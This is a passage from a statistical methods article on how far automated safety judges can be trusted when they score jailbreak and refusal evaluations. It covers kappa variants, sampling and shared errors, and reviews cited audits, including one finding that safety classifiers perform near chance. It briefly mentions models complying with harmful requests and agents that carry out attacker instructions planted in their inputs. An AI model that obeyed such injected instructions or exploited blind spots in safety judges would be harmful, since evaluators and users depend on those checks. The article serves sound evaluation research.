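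Lin and colleagues found that all 43 false positives followed one pattern. The model clearly refused and then added harmless material on the same subject, such as an explanation of the danger. They conclude that their attack success rates are upper bounds and that they have underestimated the benefit of their defence. The first conclusion is sound apart from the three misses. The second needs the judge to mislabel refusals about as often with the defence as without it, and the table combines both conditions. If the defence made refusals shorter, the judge would make fewer of these errors with the defence on, which would exaggerate the benefit. (The paper also gives the false negative rate as 3 out of 500. Out of the 186 responses that people labelled "unsafe", it is 1.6%, compared with a false positive rate of 13.7%.)

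When judges disagree on only a few responses, evaluators should replace McNemar's formula with exact coin-toss probabilities. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) compared their main judge, Llama-Guard-3-8B, with two human raters on 97 responses. The judge made five errors, all false positives, and they infer that it overcounts successful attacks and that their results for defences are therefore conservative. But five tosses of a fair coin all land the same way one time in 16, or about 6%, so a five-to-zero split narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for significance. Another of their judges, ShieldGemma-9B, tended to undercount successful attacks, missing ten responses that both raters considered compliant.

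McNemar's test doesn't measure how much two judges' compliance rates differ. With thousands of responses, it will detect differences too small to matter, so the difference in rates should be reported with the test result. A low statistic also doesn't mean that the judges agree. If each judge marks as compliant 200 responses that the other marks as refusals, the statistic is zero.

### When one label is rare

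Kappa depends heavily on how common each label is. Suppose two judges label 1,000 responses, about half of which comply, and agree on 95% of them. Both judges return "complied" for 475 responses and "refused" for another 475, and the 50 disagreements split evenly. Chance agreement is then 0.5 and kappa is 0.90.

In another evaluation, compliance is rare. Both judges return "complied" for 10 responses and "refused" for 940, and they again disagree 25 times in each direction. Each judge returns "complied" 35 times, so chance agreement is 0.035² + 0.965² = 0.932. Kappa is (0.95 − 0.932) / (1 − 0.932) ≈ 0.26.

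The low value at least partly reflects real disagreement about which responses complied. In the second evaluation, the two judges gave 70 "complied" labels in total, but only 20 of these were on responses that both labeled "complied". Agreement on "complied" alone is therefore 20/70, or 0.29, compared with 0.95 in the balanced evaluation. The formula is 2a / (2a + b + c), where a is the number of responses that both judges label "complied" and b + c is the number that only one does. Machine-learning papers call this the F1 score. The judges' 95% overall agreement in the second evaluation comes almost entirely from easy refusals, so they agree poorly if the purpose is to find the rare compliant responses.

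In a real case from Bosco and Srinivasan, two raters labelled 300 responses for compliance, refusal and coherence. They agreed on 89.0% of the compliance labels, with a kappa of 0.80, and on 90.3% of the refusal labels, with a kappa of 0.82. For coherence, agreement was only a little lower, at 85.2%, but kappa was 0.24. Bosco and Srinivasan call kappa uninformative here because nearly all the responses were coherent, and they use coherence only as a rough screen. Using it that way is sensible, but "uninformative" goes too far. The two coherence figures imply a chance agreement of about 80%, from which we can estimate that agreement on "incoherent" alone was only about a third.

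Two judges can also get a higher kappa because their compliance rates differ. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* traces both effects to Feinstein and Cicchetti, who described them as paradoxes in 1990. Byrt, Bishop and Carlin gave each effect its own index in 1993, and *Kappa Variations*, an online guide, summarises their approach. The bias index B is the difference between the two judges' compliance rates, which is 0.08 in Lin and colleagues' table. The prevalence index P is the share of responses that both judges label "complied" minus the share that both label "refused". It is −0.18 in that table and −0.93 in the skewed example. For two labels, chance agreement works out as

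pe = (1 + P² − B²) / 2.

A rare label makes P² large, which raises chance agreement and lowers kappa. A difference in compliance rates between the judges makes B² larger, which lowers chance agreement and raises kappa. This is why the lopsided errors in *SARSteer* raised kappa from 0.810 to 0.811.

### Alternatives for skewed labels

Byrt and colleagues proposed the prevalence-adjusted, bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) as a remedy. It sets the prevalence and bias indices to zero, so chance agreement is always 0.5 and the formula reduces to 2po − 1, where po is the observed agreement rate. This assumes that, by chance, each judge would give either label half the time, whatever labels the judges tend to give. PABAK is easy to compare across evaluations, but it only rescales the agreement rate and adds no information.

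*Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) introduced a second alternative, AC1, as a more stable coefficient. AC1 keeps the form of Cohen's formula but changes the chance term to 2q(1 − q), where q is the average of the two judges' compliance rates. It assumes that judges recognise most responses easily and guess only on hard ones, so little agreement is due to chance when nearly all labels are the same. In the skewed example, q is 0.035 and chance agreement is 0.068, compared with 0.932 under Cohen's formula. When the judges have equal compliance rates, the two chance terms add up to 1, so as one label gets rarer, Cohen's term approaches 1 and Gwet's approaches 0.

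The table compares the measures on the two examples and on a third case, in which one judge returns "complied" 35 times and the other returns "refused" for every response, regardless of its content.

| Measure | Balanced labels | Rare "complied" | One judge always "refused" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.965 |
| Agreement on "complied" | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0 |
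| PABAK | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| AC1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

A judge that gives every response the same label gets a kappa of 0, because its agreement with the other judge equals the other judge's frequency for that label, which is also the chance agreement. (If both judges use only that label, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.) The agreement rate, PABAK and AC1 all rank this useless judge above the one that found 10 of the same compliant responses. This is the best argument for keeping kappa in refusal evaluations, where a judge that undercounts compliance can come close to returning a single label, as two of the small models in Gao's comparison did.

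Researchers disagree about which measure to use for skewed data, where one label is much more common than the other. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), a study of biases in model judges, reports the agreement rate, PABAK and AC1 but leaves out kappa because its validation sets are deliberately skewed. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury* (2026), which tests judges on conversations with users who show signs of psychosis, uses kappa rather than the F1 score because it "handles class imbalance in a robust manner". Kappa gives a judge no credit for always choosing the common label, but its values are not comparable between datasets with different skew. In the psychosis study, kappa with the human consensus was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi, while the values for single criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. Some of that range may come from how rarely a criterion applied.

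*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports several agreement measures, with AC1 as the main one. Three expert raters labelled 200 responses. On whether the model refused, pairs of raters agreed 97.3% of the time, with an AC1 of 0.97 and an average kappa of 0.72. Only 5.2% of the labels were "refusal", and agreement on that label alone works out at about 0.74, so kappa is the better guide here if the refusals matter most. On a label concerning language, pairs of raters agreed 99.0% of the time, with an AC1 of 0.99 but an average kappa of about 0.17. The percentages imply that raters chose the rarer option for only 4 of the 600 labels, across three responses. That is too few for either measure to show much about how raters handle that option.

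### More than two judges, or more than two labels

The simplest summary of agreement on a panel of judges is the average of Cohen's kappa over all pairs. The other common choice is Fleiss' kappa. Its observed agreement, po, is the share of judge pairs that agree on a response, averaged over all responses. To get chance agreement, pe, it pools all the judges' labels, squares the overall share of each label and adds up the squares. *Statistical Methods For Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment* (2002) explains that, for two raters, Cohen's chance term uses each rater's own label frequencies, while an older measure, Scott's pi, uses the combined frequencies. Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi to larger groups. It requires the same number of labels for every response and treats the raters as interchangeable, so it cannot show whether one of them tends to disagree with the rest.

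Fleiss' kappa suits the design used in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), where six people labelled the same 30 responses as refusal, full response or non-response. Their kappa was 0.65. Each then labelled 120 further responses alone, so that the check on the judge, GPT-4o, could cover 750 responses without too much work for each person. Agreement among the raters was measured only on the 30 shared responses.

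The choice of summary statistic can considerably change how well raters appear to agree. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, five raters had an average pairwise kappa of 0.58 and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.31. The Fleiss' kappa covers only the responses that all five had labelled, so part of the difference may come from the responses and not the formula. The paper also withdraws a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71 from its first version because it could not be reproduced.

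Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected if all the labels were paired at random. It works with any number of judges and can include a response with missing verdicts as long as at least two labels remain. It can also weight disagreements by size. On Owiredu-Ashley's five-point scale, for example, a 1 against a 2 would count far less than a 1 against a 5. Ordinary kappa treats these disagreements alike, but a weighted version of Cohen's kappa can distinguish them for two judges. The weights are an assumption about how serious each disagreement is. An evenly spaced scale gives a 3 against a 4 the same weight as a 1 against a 2, although only the first can change whether an attack counts as successful.

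With two judges, two labels and no missing labels, Krippendorff's alpha is almost identical to Scott's pi. It is therefore close to Cohen's kappa unless the judges' label frequencies differ. For the table in *SARSteer*, alpha is 0.810. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports small gaps between alpha and kappa, although it states that they coincide for two raters. For one judge, Qwen 3 8B, kappa is 0.289 and alpha is 0.257 on the same benchmark.

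### Sample size

Kappa is estimated from a sample, so it should be reported with a confidence interval. *Kappa Variations* gives a simple formula for the standard error, √(po(1 − po) / n) / (1 − pe), where n is the number of responses. For Lin and colleagues' 500 responses, the standard error is 0.027. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 0.76 to 0.86.

Skewed labels make kappa less precise because its formula divides by 1 − pe. With 1,000 responses and 95% agreement, the confidence interval is 0.87 to 0.93 in the balanced example and 0.06 to 0.46 when compliance is rare. These intervals come from a simple formula that treats pe as known, which overstates the uncertainty in the skewed case. A fuller formula that accounts for estimating pe gives 0.12 to 0.40, still about five times as wide as the balanced interval. The number of responses with the rarer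 label limits precision, so adding hundreds of obvious refusals hardly helps.

Formulas of this kind are unreliable for small samples, so researchers often use the bootstrap. They draw a new sample of the same size from their labelled responses, allowing repeats, and calculate kappa. They do this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *The Granularity Gap* compares an AI judge with human raters on 73 responses, only 9 of which are positive. The bootstrap interval for kappa runs from 0.42 to 1.00, so the data are consistent with anything from mediocre to perfect agreement.

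All these intervals assume that the responses are independent. Ten responses to the same request, or twenty from the same model, tend to be difficult for a judge in the same way, and counting them as separate evidence makes the interval too narrow. Bosco and Srinivasan give an example in a different part of their study, which compares two ways of detecting harmful requests. Treating all 120 test runs as independent gave an interval of 0.035 to 0.057 for the difference in performance. Grouping the runs by the eight categories of harm gave an interval of 0.013 to 0.080, which is three times as wide. For judges, the equivalent is to resample whole requests or whole models in the bootstrap.

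### Sampling and pooling

Evaluators often choose validation responses so that both labels are well represented. This gives them enough compliant responses to study, but it also changes kappa. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) compared its keyword judge with an independent judge on 160 responses. The independent judge labeled exactly half of them refusals, and the two judges agreed on 125. In 34 of the 35 disagreements, only the independent judge labeled the response a refusal, and in the other, only the keyword judge did. When one judge's labels are evenly split, chance agreement is 0.5 however the other judge's labels are split, so kappa here is 0.56.

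If the same judges, with the same error rates, labeled responses from a model that refuses 90% of the time, the agreement rate would drop to 62% and kappa to 0.21, because the keyword judge finds only 57.5% of refusals. A kappa from a balanced sample therefore does not apply to the full evaluation, although the error rates behind it can if the responses are of the same kind.

Pooling the 160 responses also hides how much agreement varied. They came from a model whose internal activations the researchers had altered at eight strengths, with 20 responses at each. Agreement was 60% at the second-highest strength and 50% at the highest, where the model mostly produced repetitive text without any refusal phrases. Since half the responses at each strength were refusals, these figures correspond to kappas of 0.2 and 0. At the other six strengths combined, kappa was about 0.72. The pooled kappa of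 0.56 therefore understates the keyword judge's agreement at those six strengths and overstates it at the two highest.

Pooling groups of responses can also make two judges appear to agree beyond chance when they don't within either group. Suppose two judges label 500 responses to harmless requests and 500 to harmful ones. Each judge independently picks 90% of the first group and 10% of the second at random and labels those responses "complied".

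| | Both "complied" | Disagree | Both "refused" | Agreement rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests | 405 | 90 | 5 | 82% | 0 |
| Harmful requests | 5 | 90 | 405 | 82% | 0 |
| All requests | 410 | 180 | 410 | 82% | 0.64 |

The pooled kappa of 0.64 reflects both judges' real ability to tell harmless requests from harmful ones, but that ability doesn't help decide which harmful requests a model complied with. Pooling a model that nearly always refuses with one that nearly always complies similarly raises kappa.

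*MetaSteer* (2026) shows why it is useful to report agreement for each method as well as overall. Three closed judges, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the output of models modified with various methods. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.81 across all methods, but agreement was strongest for two of them and noticeably weaker for others. The paper concludes that the judges agree well on relative order but are not interchangeable for fine distinctions. If the methods differ greatly in how well they work, some of the pooled agreement will come from those differences, and the values for individual methods are a better guide for comparing two similar ones.

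### What counts as a good kappa

Papers often describe kappa in words, using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. Values up to 0.20 are "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". These boundaries are conventions that Landis and Koch based on their own judgment, without offering evidence. For Krippendorff's alpha, *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025) cites a stricter scale, on which agreement is low below 0.67, acceptable up to 0.80 and strong above that. A value of 0.65 is therefore "low" as an alpha but "substantial" as a kappa, even though the two formulas are nearly the same. Lin and colleagues call their 0.811 "substantial", although it falls in the "almost perfect" band. Its interval runs from 0.76 to 0.86, so either label could apply.

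A fixed scale also doesn't account for how common each label is or how many labels there are. If two judges each label 85% of compliant responses and 85% of refusals correctly, with unrelated errors, their kappa is 0.49 ("moderate") when half the responses comply and 0.26 ("fair") when 10% do. With three equally common labels and the same accuracy, it would be 0.60.

Norman and colleagues found that the same judge's kappa can vary widely between benchmarks. They had 21 models from nine providers make about 541,000 judgments, mostly about which of two answers was better, and compared these with the reference labels of three benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B reached a kappa of 0.465 on MT-Bench, 0.283 on JudgeBench and 0.769 on RewardBench, which on Landis and Koch's scale is moderate, fair and substantial agreement. It ranked 5th of the 21 models on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, so the differences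 are not only due to some benchmarks giving every model higher values.

Their main finding is that judges look much better when measured by agreement rate than by kappa. The average gap was 38.6 percentage points on MT-Bench, 23.7 on JudgeBench and 10.2 on RewardBench, and on MT-Bench it was at least 33.8 points for every judge. They recommend that evaluators report kappa or alpha as the main figure, alongside the agreement rate.

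But correcting for chance cannot explain a gap as large as the one on MT-Bench. The gap between observed agreement (po) and kappa is always (1 − po) × pe / (1 − pe), where pe is chance agreement. Norman and colleagues put chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one third, because there are three possible verdicts: the first answer is better, the second is better, or they tie. A judge with 85% agreement should then have a kappa of 0.775, which is 7.5 points lower, but they report 0.48. This is probably because the two figures cover different comparisons. The agreement rate leaves out those that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them, so a judge that rarely declares a tie gets a much lower kappa for reasons unrelated to chance. Norman and colleagues also write that balanced labels raise chance agreement, but balanced labels keep it low.

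RewardBench gives a fairer picture because its reference labels have no ties. When two labels are equally common, the expected gap between raw agreement (po) and kappa is 1 − po. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the reference on 94.3% of the pairs, so the expected gap is 5.7 points, close to the 6.4 that Norman and colleagues found. Reporting kappa is still good advice, but kappa and raw agreement must be calculated from the same responses.

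The standard program for loading RewardBench always puts the better answer first, so the correct label is the same for every pair, and every judge gets a kappa of exactly 0, however good it is. When Norman and colleagues randomised the order, kappa ranged from 0.616 to 0.898. A refusal judge would also get a kappa of 0 if people had labelled every response in its validation set "refused".

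## Why two judges can agree and both be wrong

Kappa and the agreement rate compare two judges only with each other, so two judges that mislabel the same responses in the same way will get a high kappa, just like two judges that label them correctly.

### One table, three compliance rates

Suppose judges A and B label 1,000 responses to harmful requests.

| | B: "complied" | B: "refused" | Total |
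|---|---|---|---|
| A: "complied" | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| A: "refused" | 50 | 700 | 750 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

The two judges agree on 90% of the responses. Chance agreement is 0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.73, which is substantial on the Landis and Koch scale. Both judges give a compliance rate of 25%, so their disagreements split evenly and McNemar's test shows no significant difference between the two rates. Many evaluators would publish the 25% figure without further checks.

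Suppose people read and label all 1,000 responses. Each row of the next table shows a result they could get with A's and B's labels unchanged.

| True compliance rate | Compliant among the 200 both call "complied" | Compliant among the 100 disagreements | Compliant among the 700 both call "refused" | Errors per judge | Each judge's kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 120 | 0 | 0 | 130 | 0.58 |
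| 20% | 200 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0.86 |
| 40% | 200 | 100 | 100 | 150 | 0.67 |

If the true rate is 12%, both judges have labelled the same 80 refusals "complied". That could easily happen if the model refuses and then adds harmless material on the subject, as it did in all 43 false positives in Lin and colleagues' data. If the true rate is 40%, both judges have missed the same 100 compliant responses. All four general models missed one such response in Lim and colleagues' data, which opened with a warning.

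The three rows are only examples. Any true rate from 0% to 100% fits the judges' table, because it doesn't restrict what people would find when they read the responses. The kappa of 0.73 between the judges also doesn't predict their kappa with people, which is higher in one row and lower in the other two.

### What disagreement proves

When there are only two labels and the judges disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. Each disagreement therefore adds one error to the judges' combined total, and each shared error adds two:

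errors of A + errors of B = disagreements + 2 × shared errors.

If two judges disagree on 100 of 1,000 responses, their error rates must add up to at least 10%, because at least one judge is wrong in each disagreement. At least one judge is therefore wrong on 5% or more of the responses. Evaluators can calculate this minimum without human labels. In *Look Before You Steer*, for example, the keyword judge and the independent judge agreed on 125 of 160 responses (78%), so their error rates must add up to at least 22%, and at least one of them mislabelled 11% or more. At 98% agreement the minimum would be only 2%, but the true error rates could be far higher because both judges can be wrong on responses where they agree.

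Agreement between two judges puts no useful upper limit on their error rates. If A and B were both wrong on all 900 responses on which they agree, their error rates would add up to 190%. Nobody expects real judges to be wrong that often, but that expectation comes from checking judges against people, not from the table.

Agreement between two judges is much more informative once people have checked one of them. Where two judges agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so their error rates can't differ by more than their disagreement rate. If judge A is wrong on 4% of responses and judge B disagrees with A on 10%, B must be wrong on between 6% and 14%. These limits apply only to responses of the kind that people checked.

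Without human labels, even unanimous agreement doesn't show that the judges are right. In *ADVERSA*, all three judges agreed on each of the four successful attacks. They may well have been right, but the scores would look the same if all three had overrated those responses.

### Five unknowns and three numbers

The two judges' labels alone don't provide enough information to calculate the true compliance rate. There are five unknowns: the compliance rate itself, plus a false positive rate and a false negative rate for each judge. The table has four counts, but they must add up to 1,000, so only three of them are independent.

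Five unknowns are enough only if the judges' errors are independent. Among responses that truly comply, a miss by A must not change the chance of a miss by B, and the same must hold for false positives among true refusals. Without this assumption, there are two more unknowns: how often both judges miss the same compliant responses and how often both mislabel the same refusals.

If the errors are independent, and both judges return "complied" more often for compliant responses than for refusals, the table above allows only true rates between 19.6% and 31.3%. At the lower end, each judge finds every compliant response but labels 6.7% of refusals "complied". At the upper end, each judge labels every refusal correctly but misses 20% of compliant responses. The 12% and 40% rows are ruled out because they require too many shared errors. In the 40% row, each judge misses 150 of 400 compliant responses,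 so independent judges would both miss about 56 of them, but both must miss 100 to match the table.

A third judge settles the remaining uncertainty. Three judges can produce eight combinations of labels, which give seven independent numbers to match the seven unknowns (the compliance rate and two error rates for each judge). Suppose the third judge has the same error rates as the other two. If the true compliance rate is 31.3% and each judge misses a fifth of the compliant responses, all three will agree on "complied" for 160 responses. If the true rate is 19.6% and they miss none, all three will agree on "complied" for 197. We can therefore tell the two cases apart by counting the unanimous "complied" labels.

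A second set of responses can take the place of the third judge. Hui and Walter (1980) developed this method for medical tests, because doctors often lack a perfect test to compare the others with. To apply it here, the same two judges label responses from two models with different compliance rates. The table of paired labels for each model gives three numbers, so the two tables give six. There are also six unknowns, which are the two compliance rates and the judges' four error rates. For example, suppose the second model refuses everything. Judges that never mislabel a refusal will return no "complied" labels, while judges with a false positive rate of 6.7% will each return about 67 per 1,000 responses.

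Each of these calculations has a second solution, in which the true labels are swapped. A compliance rate of 31.3% with fairly good judges becomes 68.8% with judges that are wrong most of the time. The judges' labels are identical in both cases, so the evaluator has to assume that the judges do better than chance.

### How shared errors break the calculation

Suppose the three judges who miss a fifth of the compliant responses also all label another 100 compliant responses "refused" because they open with a long apology. These 100 were already among the unanimous refusals, so the counts don't change. The calculation still returns 31.3%, but the true compliance rate is now 41.3%.

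Adding more judges does not help if they all make the same mistake. The calculation finds the two groups of responses that the judges distinguish, which may not match what people would call compliance and refusal. If every judge treats an apology as a refusal, one group will be responses that comply without apologising, the other will be everything else, and the seven equations will still fit perfectly.

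Hui and Walter's method fails for the same reason. It also assumes that each judge has the same error rates on both models, but a judge's errors depend on how a model words its responses. In *Look Before You Steer*, the keyword judge's agreement with the other judge fell to chance level once the altered model produced mostly repetitive text. An evaluator who combined responses from before and after that point would be solving for fixed error rates that the keyword judge doesn't have.

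Evaluators can test for some kinds of dependence between judges. Four judges supply 15 numbers for nine unknowns, so if two of them share errors that the others don't make, equations that assume independent errors will no longer fit. But errors that all the judges share can be detected only by comparing their labels with an outside standard, usually the judgments of people who read the responses.

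### An audit with 6,642 human labels

Schwinn and colleagues (2026) compared safety judges with 6,642 human labels and likened the judges to a coin flip in their paper's title, *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They drew 100 harmful requests at random from HarmBench and sent them, with and without adversarial changes, to four open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. StrongREJECT's fine-tuned judge then scored the responses from 0 to 1, and people labelled only those that scored above 0.5.

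The team labelled 2,370 responses and hired people through Labelbox, a data-labelling company, to label the other 4,272. The hired labellers first had to pass a ten-question quiz. They saw the original request and rated the response from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the team counted any rating of 3 or more as harmful. The ratings measured whether the model went along with the request, even if its instructions would not work, so "harmful" here is close to "complied". When the team reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments, it agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-not labels.

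The audit tested Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. For the main comparison, the team selected 2,746 responses, half of which people had labeled harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The HarmBench classifier was right on only 45% of the responses that Llama-3.1-8B gave to unmodified requests, and on 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. In Gao's comparison, which used HarmBench's own validation set, it was right on about 90% of responses.

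Changing the cutoff would not fix these judges. For JailJudge, a randomly chosen harmful response from Llama-3.1-8B scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Guessing would give 50%, so the scores barely distinguish harmful from harmless responses, and no cutoff can separate them well.

Schwinn and colleagues then tested whether agreement between judges predicts correct labels. They gave each response a concordance score, 1 − H(p), where p is the share of judges that labelled it harmful and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) measures how evenly the votes split. With four judges, the score is 1 if all agree, 0.19 if one dissents and 0 if they split two against two. They averaged the scores for each of the 100 requests. For several requests, the average was close to 1 but the judges consistently contradicted the human labels, and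 comparing the judges with each other could not have revealed these shared errors.

A leave-one-out test shows how much the four judges' errors overlap. It measures how often one judge is right on the responses that the other three all mislabelled. Three of the judges were right on 51% to 59% of all responses but on only 17% to 30% of these, so they were poor safeguards where the others failed. When exactly one of the other three was right, the remaining judge was right 34% to 45% of the time, depending on which judge was left out.

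The final collection of hard cases is another measure of how much the judges' errors overlap. It contains 971 responses on which at most one of the four judges was right, or 35% of the 2,746 balanced responses they presumably came from. If each judge were right on 55% of responses and their errors were independent, the share would be about 24%.

This overlap may arise because particular responses are hard for several judges to label correctly, or because all the judges favour the same label. The leave-one-out table can't distinguish these explanations. Suppose every judge labels 95% of harmful responses and 90% of harmless ones "harmful", and their errors are otherwise independent. Each judge would be right on about 53% of a balanced set. Responses that three of them mislabel would nearly all be harmless, so the fourth would be right on only about 10% of those. A shared bias of this kind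 is easier to deal with because the three-judge calculation can estimate it. Running the leave-one-out test separately on harmless and harmful responses would show which explanation is right.

The selection of responses also makes the judges look worse than they would in a complete evaluation. People labelled only responses that StrongREJECT's judge had flagged, so the easy refusals are missing. Other judges will often make the same mistake when one judge wrongly labels a response harmful, so the sample also contains unusually many shared false positives. Suppose a screening judge flags 100 of 1,000 responses, and a second judge is right on half of those but on 99% of the other 900. The second judge's overall accuracy would be 94%. The near-chance accuracy in the audit therefore does not mean that judges are wrong on half of all responses.

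However, a judge with 94% accuracy could still report a badly wrong compliance rate, since most of its "complied" labels would fall on the flagged responses. People may have rejected most of the flags in this audit. The paper counts 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless responses, but it gives the harmful share as 78% and the harmless share as 22%, which reverses the percentages, and it also calls the split fairly balanced. The counts are probably correct, because the paper says that the number of responses falls as the rating rises from 1 to 5. In that case, StrongREJECT's judge was wrong about 78% of the responses it flagged.

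Nobody read the responses that the screening judge passed as safe, so the audit cannot show how many compliant responses that judge missed. Shared false negatives could be as common as shared false positives, or they could be rare. The results also cover only four open-weight judges that existed in 2024, one of them built on Llama 2. They show that judges can have high agreement and still make systematic errors, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens with current closed judges.

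### Clearer instructions can raise agreement alone

*Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested whether clarifying an ambiguous rubric reduces disagreement between judges. It used five judges: three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from Google. The judges rated news summaries, checked answers to medical questions against doctors' criteria, and rated replies in conversations. None of the tasks involved refusals.

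The procedure has four steps:

1. A model splits the rubric into single criteria.
2. All five judges apply each criterion to a small set of examples.
3. The procedure picks the criteria on which pairs of judges disagree most often.
4. An editing model, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrites those criteria, using the disputed examples and the judges' reasons.

The procedure uses no human labels. For comparison, Han and Kim had the same model edit an equal number of criteria that the procedure had not picked. They fixed their hypotheses and tests before the evaluation.

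On the news summaries, clarifying the disputed criteria raised Krippendorff's alpha among the judges from 0.577 to 0.646, while editing the other criteria had almost no effect. But agreement with experts did not improve. The rank correlation between the judges' average ratings and the experts' went from 0.501 to 0.494, a change of −0.007 (95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). Editing the undisputed criteria instead gave a slightly higher correlation, 0.516, although the difference between the two edited rubrics could be due to chance.

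On the other two tasks, the edits produced no clear change in either kind of agreement. Alpha rose by 0.027 for the conversations, less than the 0.05 that Han and Kim set as the smallest effect worth counting, and fell by 0.012 for the medical answers. Their finding of higher consensus without better judgment is therefore based on one dataset. The interval for the news summaries also doesn't rule out a small improvement, and three of the five judges came from the same family as the editing model, which may have written criteria that suited models in that family.

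If a criterion has two possible readings, an editor without human labels can choose one and get all the judges to follow it, but can't know which one the human labelers used. A refusal rubric that doesn't mention partial compliance would have this problem. Adding "count partial help as a refusal" would settle many disagreements between judges, but if the human labelers had counted partial help as compliance, it would also turn some of those disagreements into shared errors.

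Changes to a rubric can help when evaluators check them against human labels, as they did with the stricter prompt in *Refuse without Refusal*. If evaluators tune a rubric only to make the judges agree, the judges can end up agreeing on the wrong interpretation.

### When models agree more closely than people

Two automated judges sometimes agree with each other more closely than people do. *ASPI* (Sehwag, Shan and colleagues, 2026) studied whether AI agents carry out instructions that an attacker has planted in the material they receive. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 judged the agents' behaviour, and three people labelled a sample of 200 cases. The average kappa between the two models was 0.942 on whether the agent had fully complied with the attacker. Fleiss' kappa among the three people was 0.775, and the kappa between their consensus and one of the models was 0.905.

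Sehwag and colleagues take these figures as support for their judges. The 0.905 does support them, since it is the only one of the three that compares a model with people. It can exceed the 0.775 among the individual raters because a consensus removes many of their individual errors. The 0.942 adds little support, because shared errors would raise it too.

We can use these figures to estimate roughly how many errors the models share. If the models and the consensus use each label at about the same rate, the number of disagreements between any two of them is proportional to 1 − kappa, which is 0.058 for the two models and 0.095 for a model and the consensus. If the other model departs from the consensus equally often, the two models' departures add up to 0.190. Disagreements between the models account for 0.058 of this, so the remaining 0.132 must be shared, or 0.066 for each model. Each model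 would then share about 70% of its departures from the consensus with the other. If their errors were independent, the share would be much lower.

The people often disagreed among themselves, so in some of those departures the models may have been right and the people wrong. The figures are also less precise than three decimals suggest, because they are averages over eight experimental conditions, each with about 25 cases if the sample was divided evenly. The kappa between the models was exactly 1 in three of these conditions. In one of the three, the paper explains, almost no attacks succeeded, which left little to disagree about. The paper also doesn't state whether the 0.775 covers two labels or all five. If it covers all five, it should be compared with the models' five-label kappa of 0.864, which would make the gap between models and people much smaller than it looks.

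### Do related models share more errors?

If shared training produces shared errors, judges from the same family should agree more closely than judges from different families, but two recent studies appear to conflict on whether they do.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) asked judges to mark the first mistake in each of 57 coding-agent records, 47 from failed attempts and 10 from successful ones. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, two OpenAI models of the same generation, gave the same answer for 52 records. The next most similar pair, GPT-5.5 and the older OpenAI model o3, agreed on only 21. Because the agents' runs averaged about 61 steps, two judges would rarely pick the same step by chance.

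Unusually, the researchers could test the judges' answers on this task without relying on anyone's reading of the attempts. They restarted the agent from many points in each failed attempt, on average 331 times per attempt, and measured its chance of success from each point. The decisive step is the one where that chance fell most. The two GPT-6 judges each marked a step in 46 of the 47 failed attempts, but each named the decisive step only 3 times. For each judge, 30 of the 46 marked steps did not lower the agent's chance of success. Both judges also reported a mistake in 8 of the 10 successful attempts.

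The comparison is somewhat unfair to the judges because they were looking for the first mistake, which may not be the step that decided the outcome. A human annotator with the same instructions also rarely found the decisive step (2 of 23 answers). Still, an evaluator who took the GPT-6 judges' 91% agreement as evidence that they had found the causes of failure would almost always have been wrong.

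Fujiyama and Shamim (2026), in *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing*, found that shared lineage hardly affected how often models agreed. They had six open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters decide whether reported security weaknesses were real. Fleiss' kappa for the group was 0.683. Pairs with a shared lineage agreed only 0.040 more than other pairs, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 30% of the time.

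But six judges form only 15 pairs, and few of those share a lineage, so the study could easily miss a real effect. Lineage is also hard to define for these models. Three are Qwen models, and the 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 is itself a Qwen model that DeepSeek retrained on the output of its larger model, so it could reasonably count in either family.

The choice of individual judges mattered more. In a related test with three judges at a time, Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.545 to 0.883 on the same findings, depending only on which judges Fujiyama and Shamim included. Two studies that report kappas of 0.88 and 0.55 may therefore differ only in their choice of judges. Repeating the runs would not reveal this, because each judge gave nearly the same answers every time.

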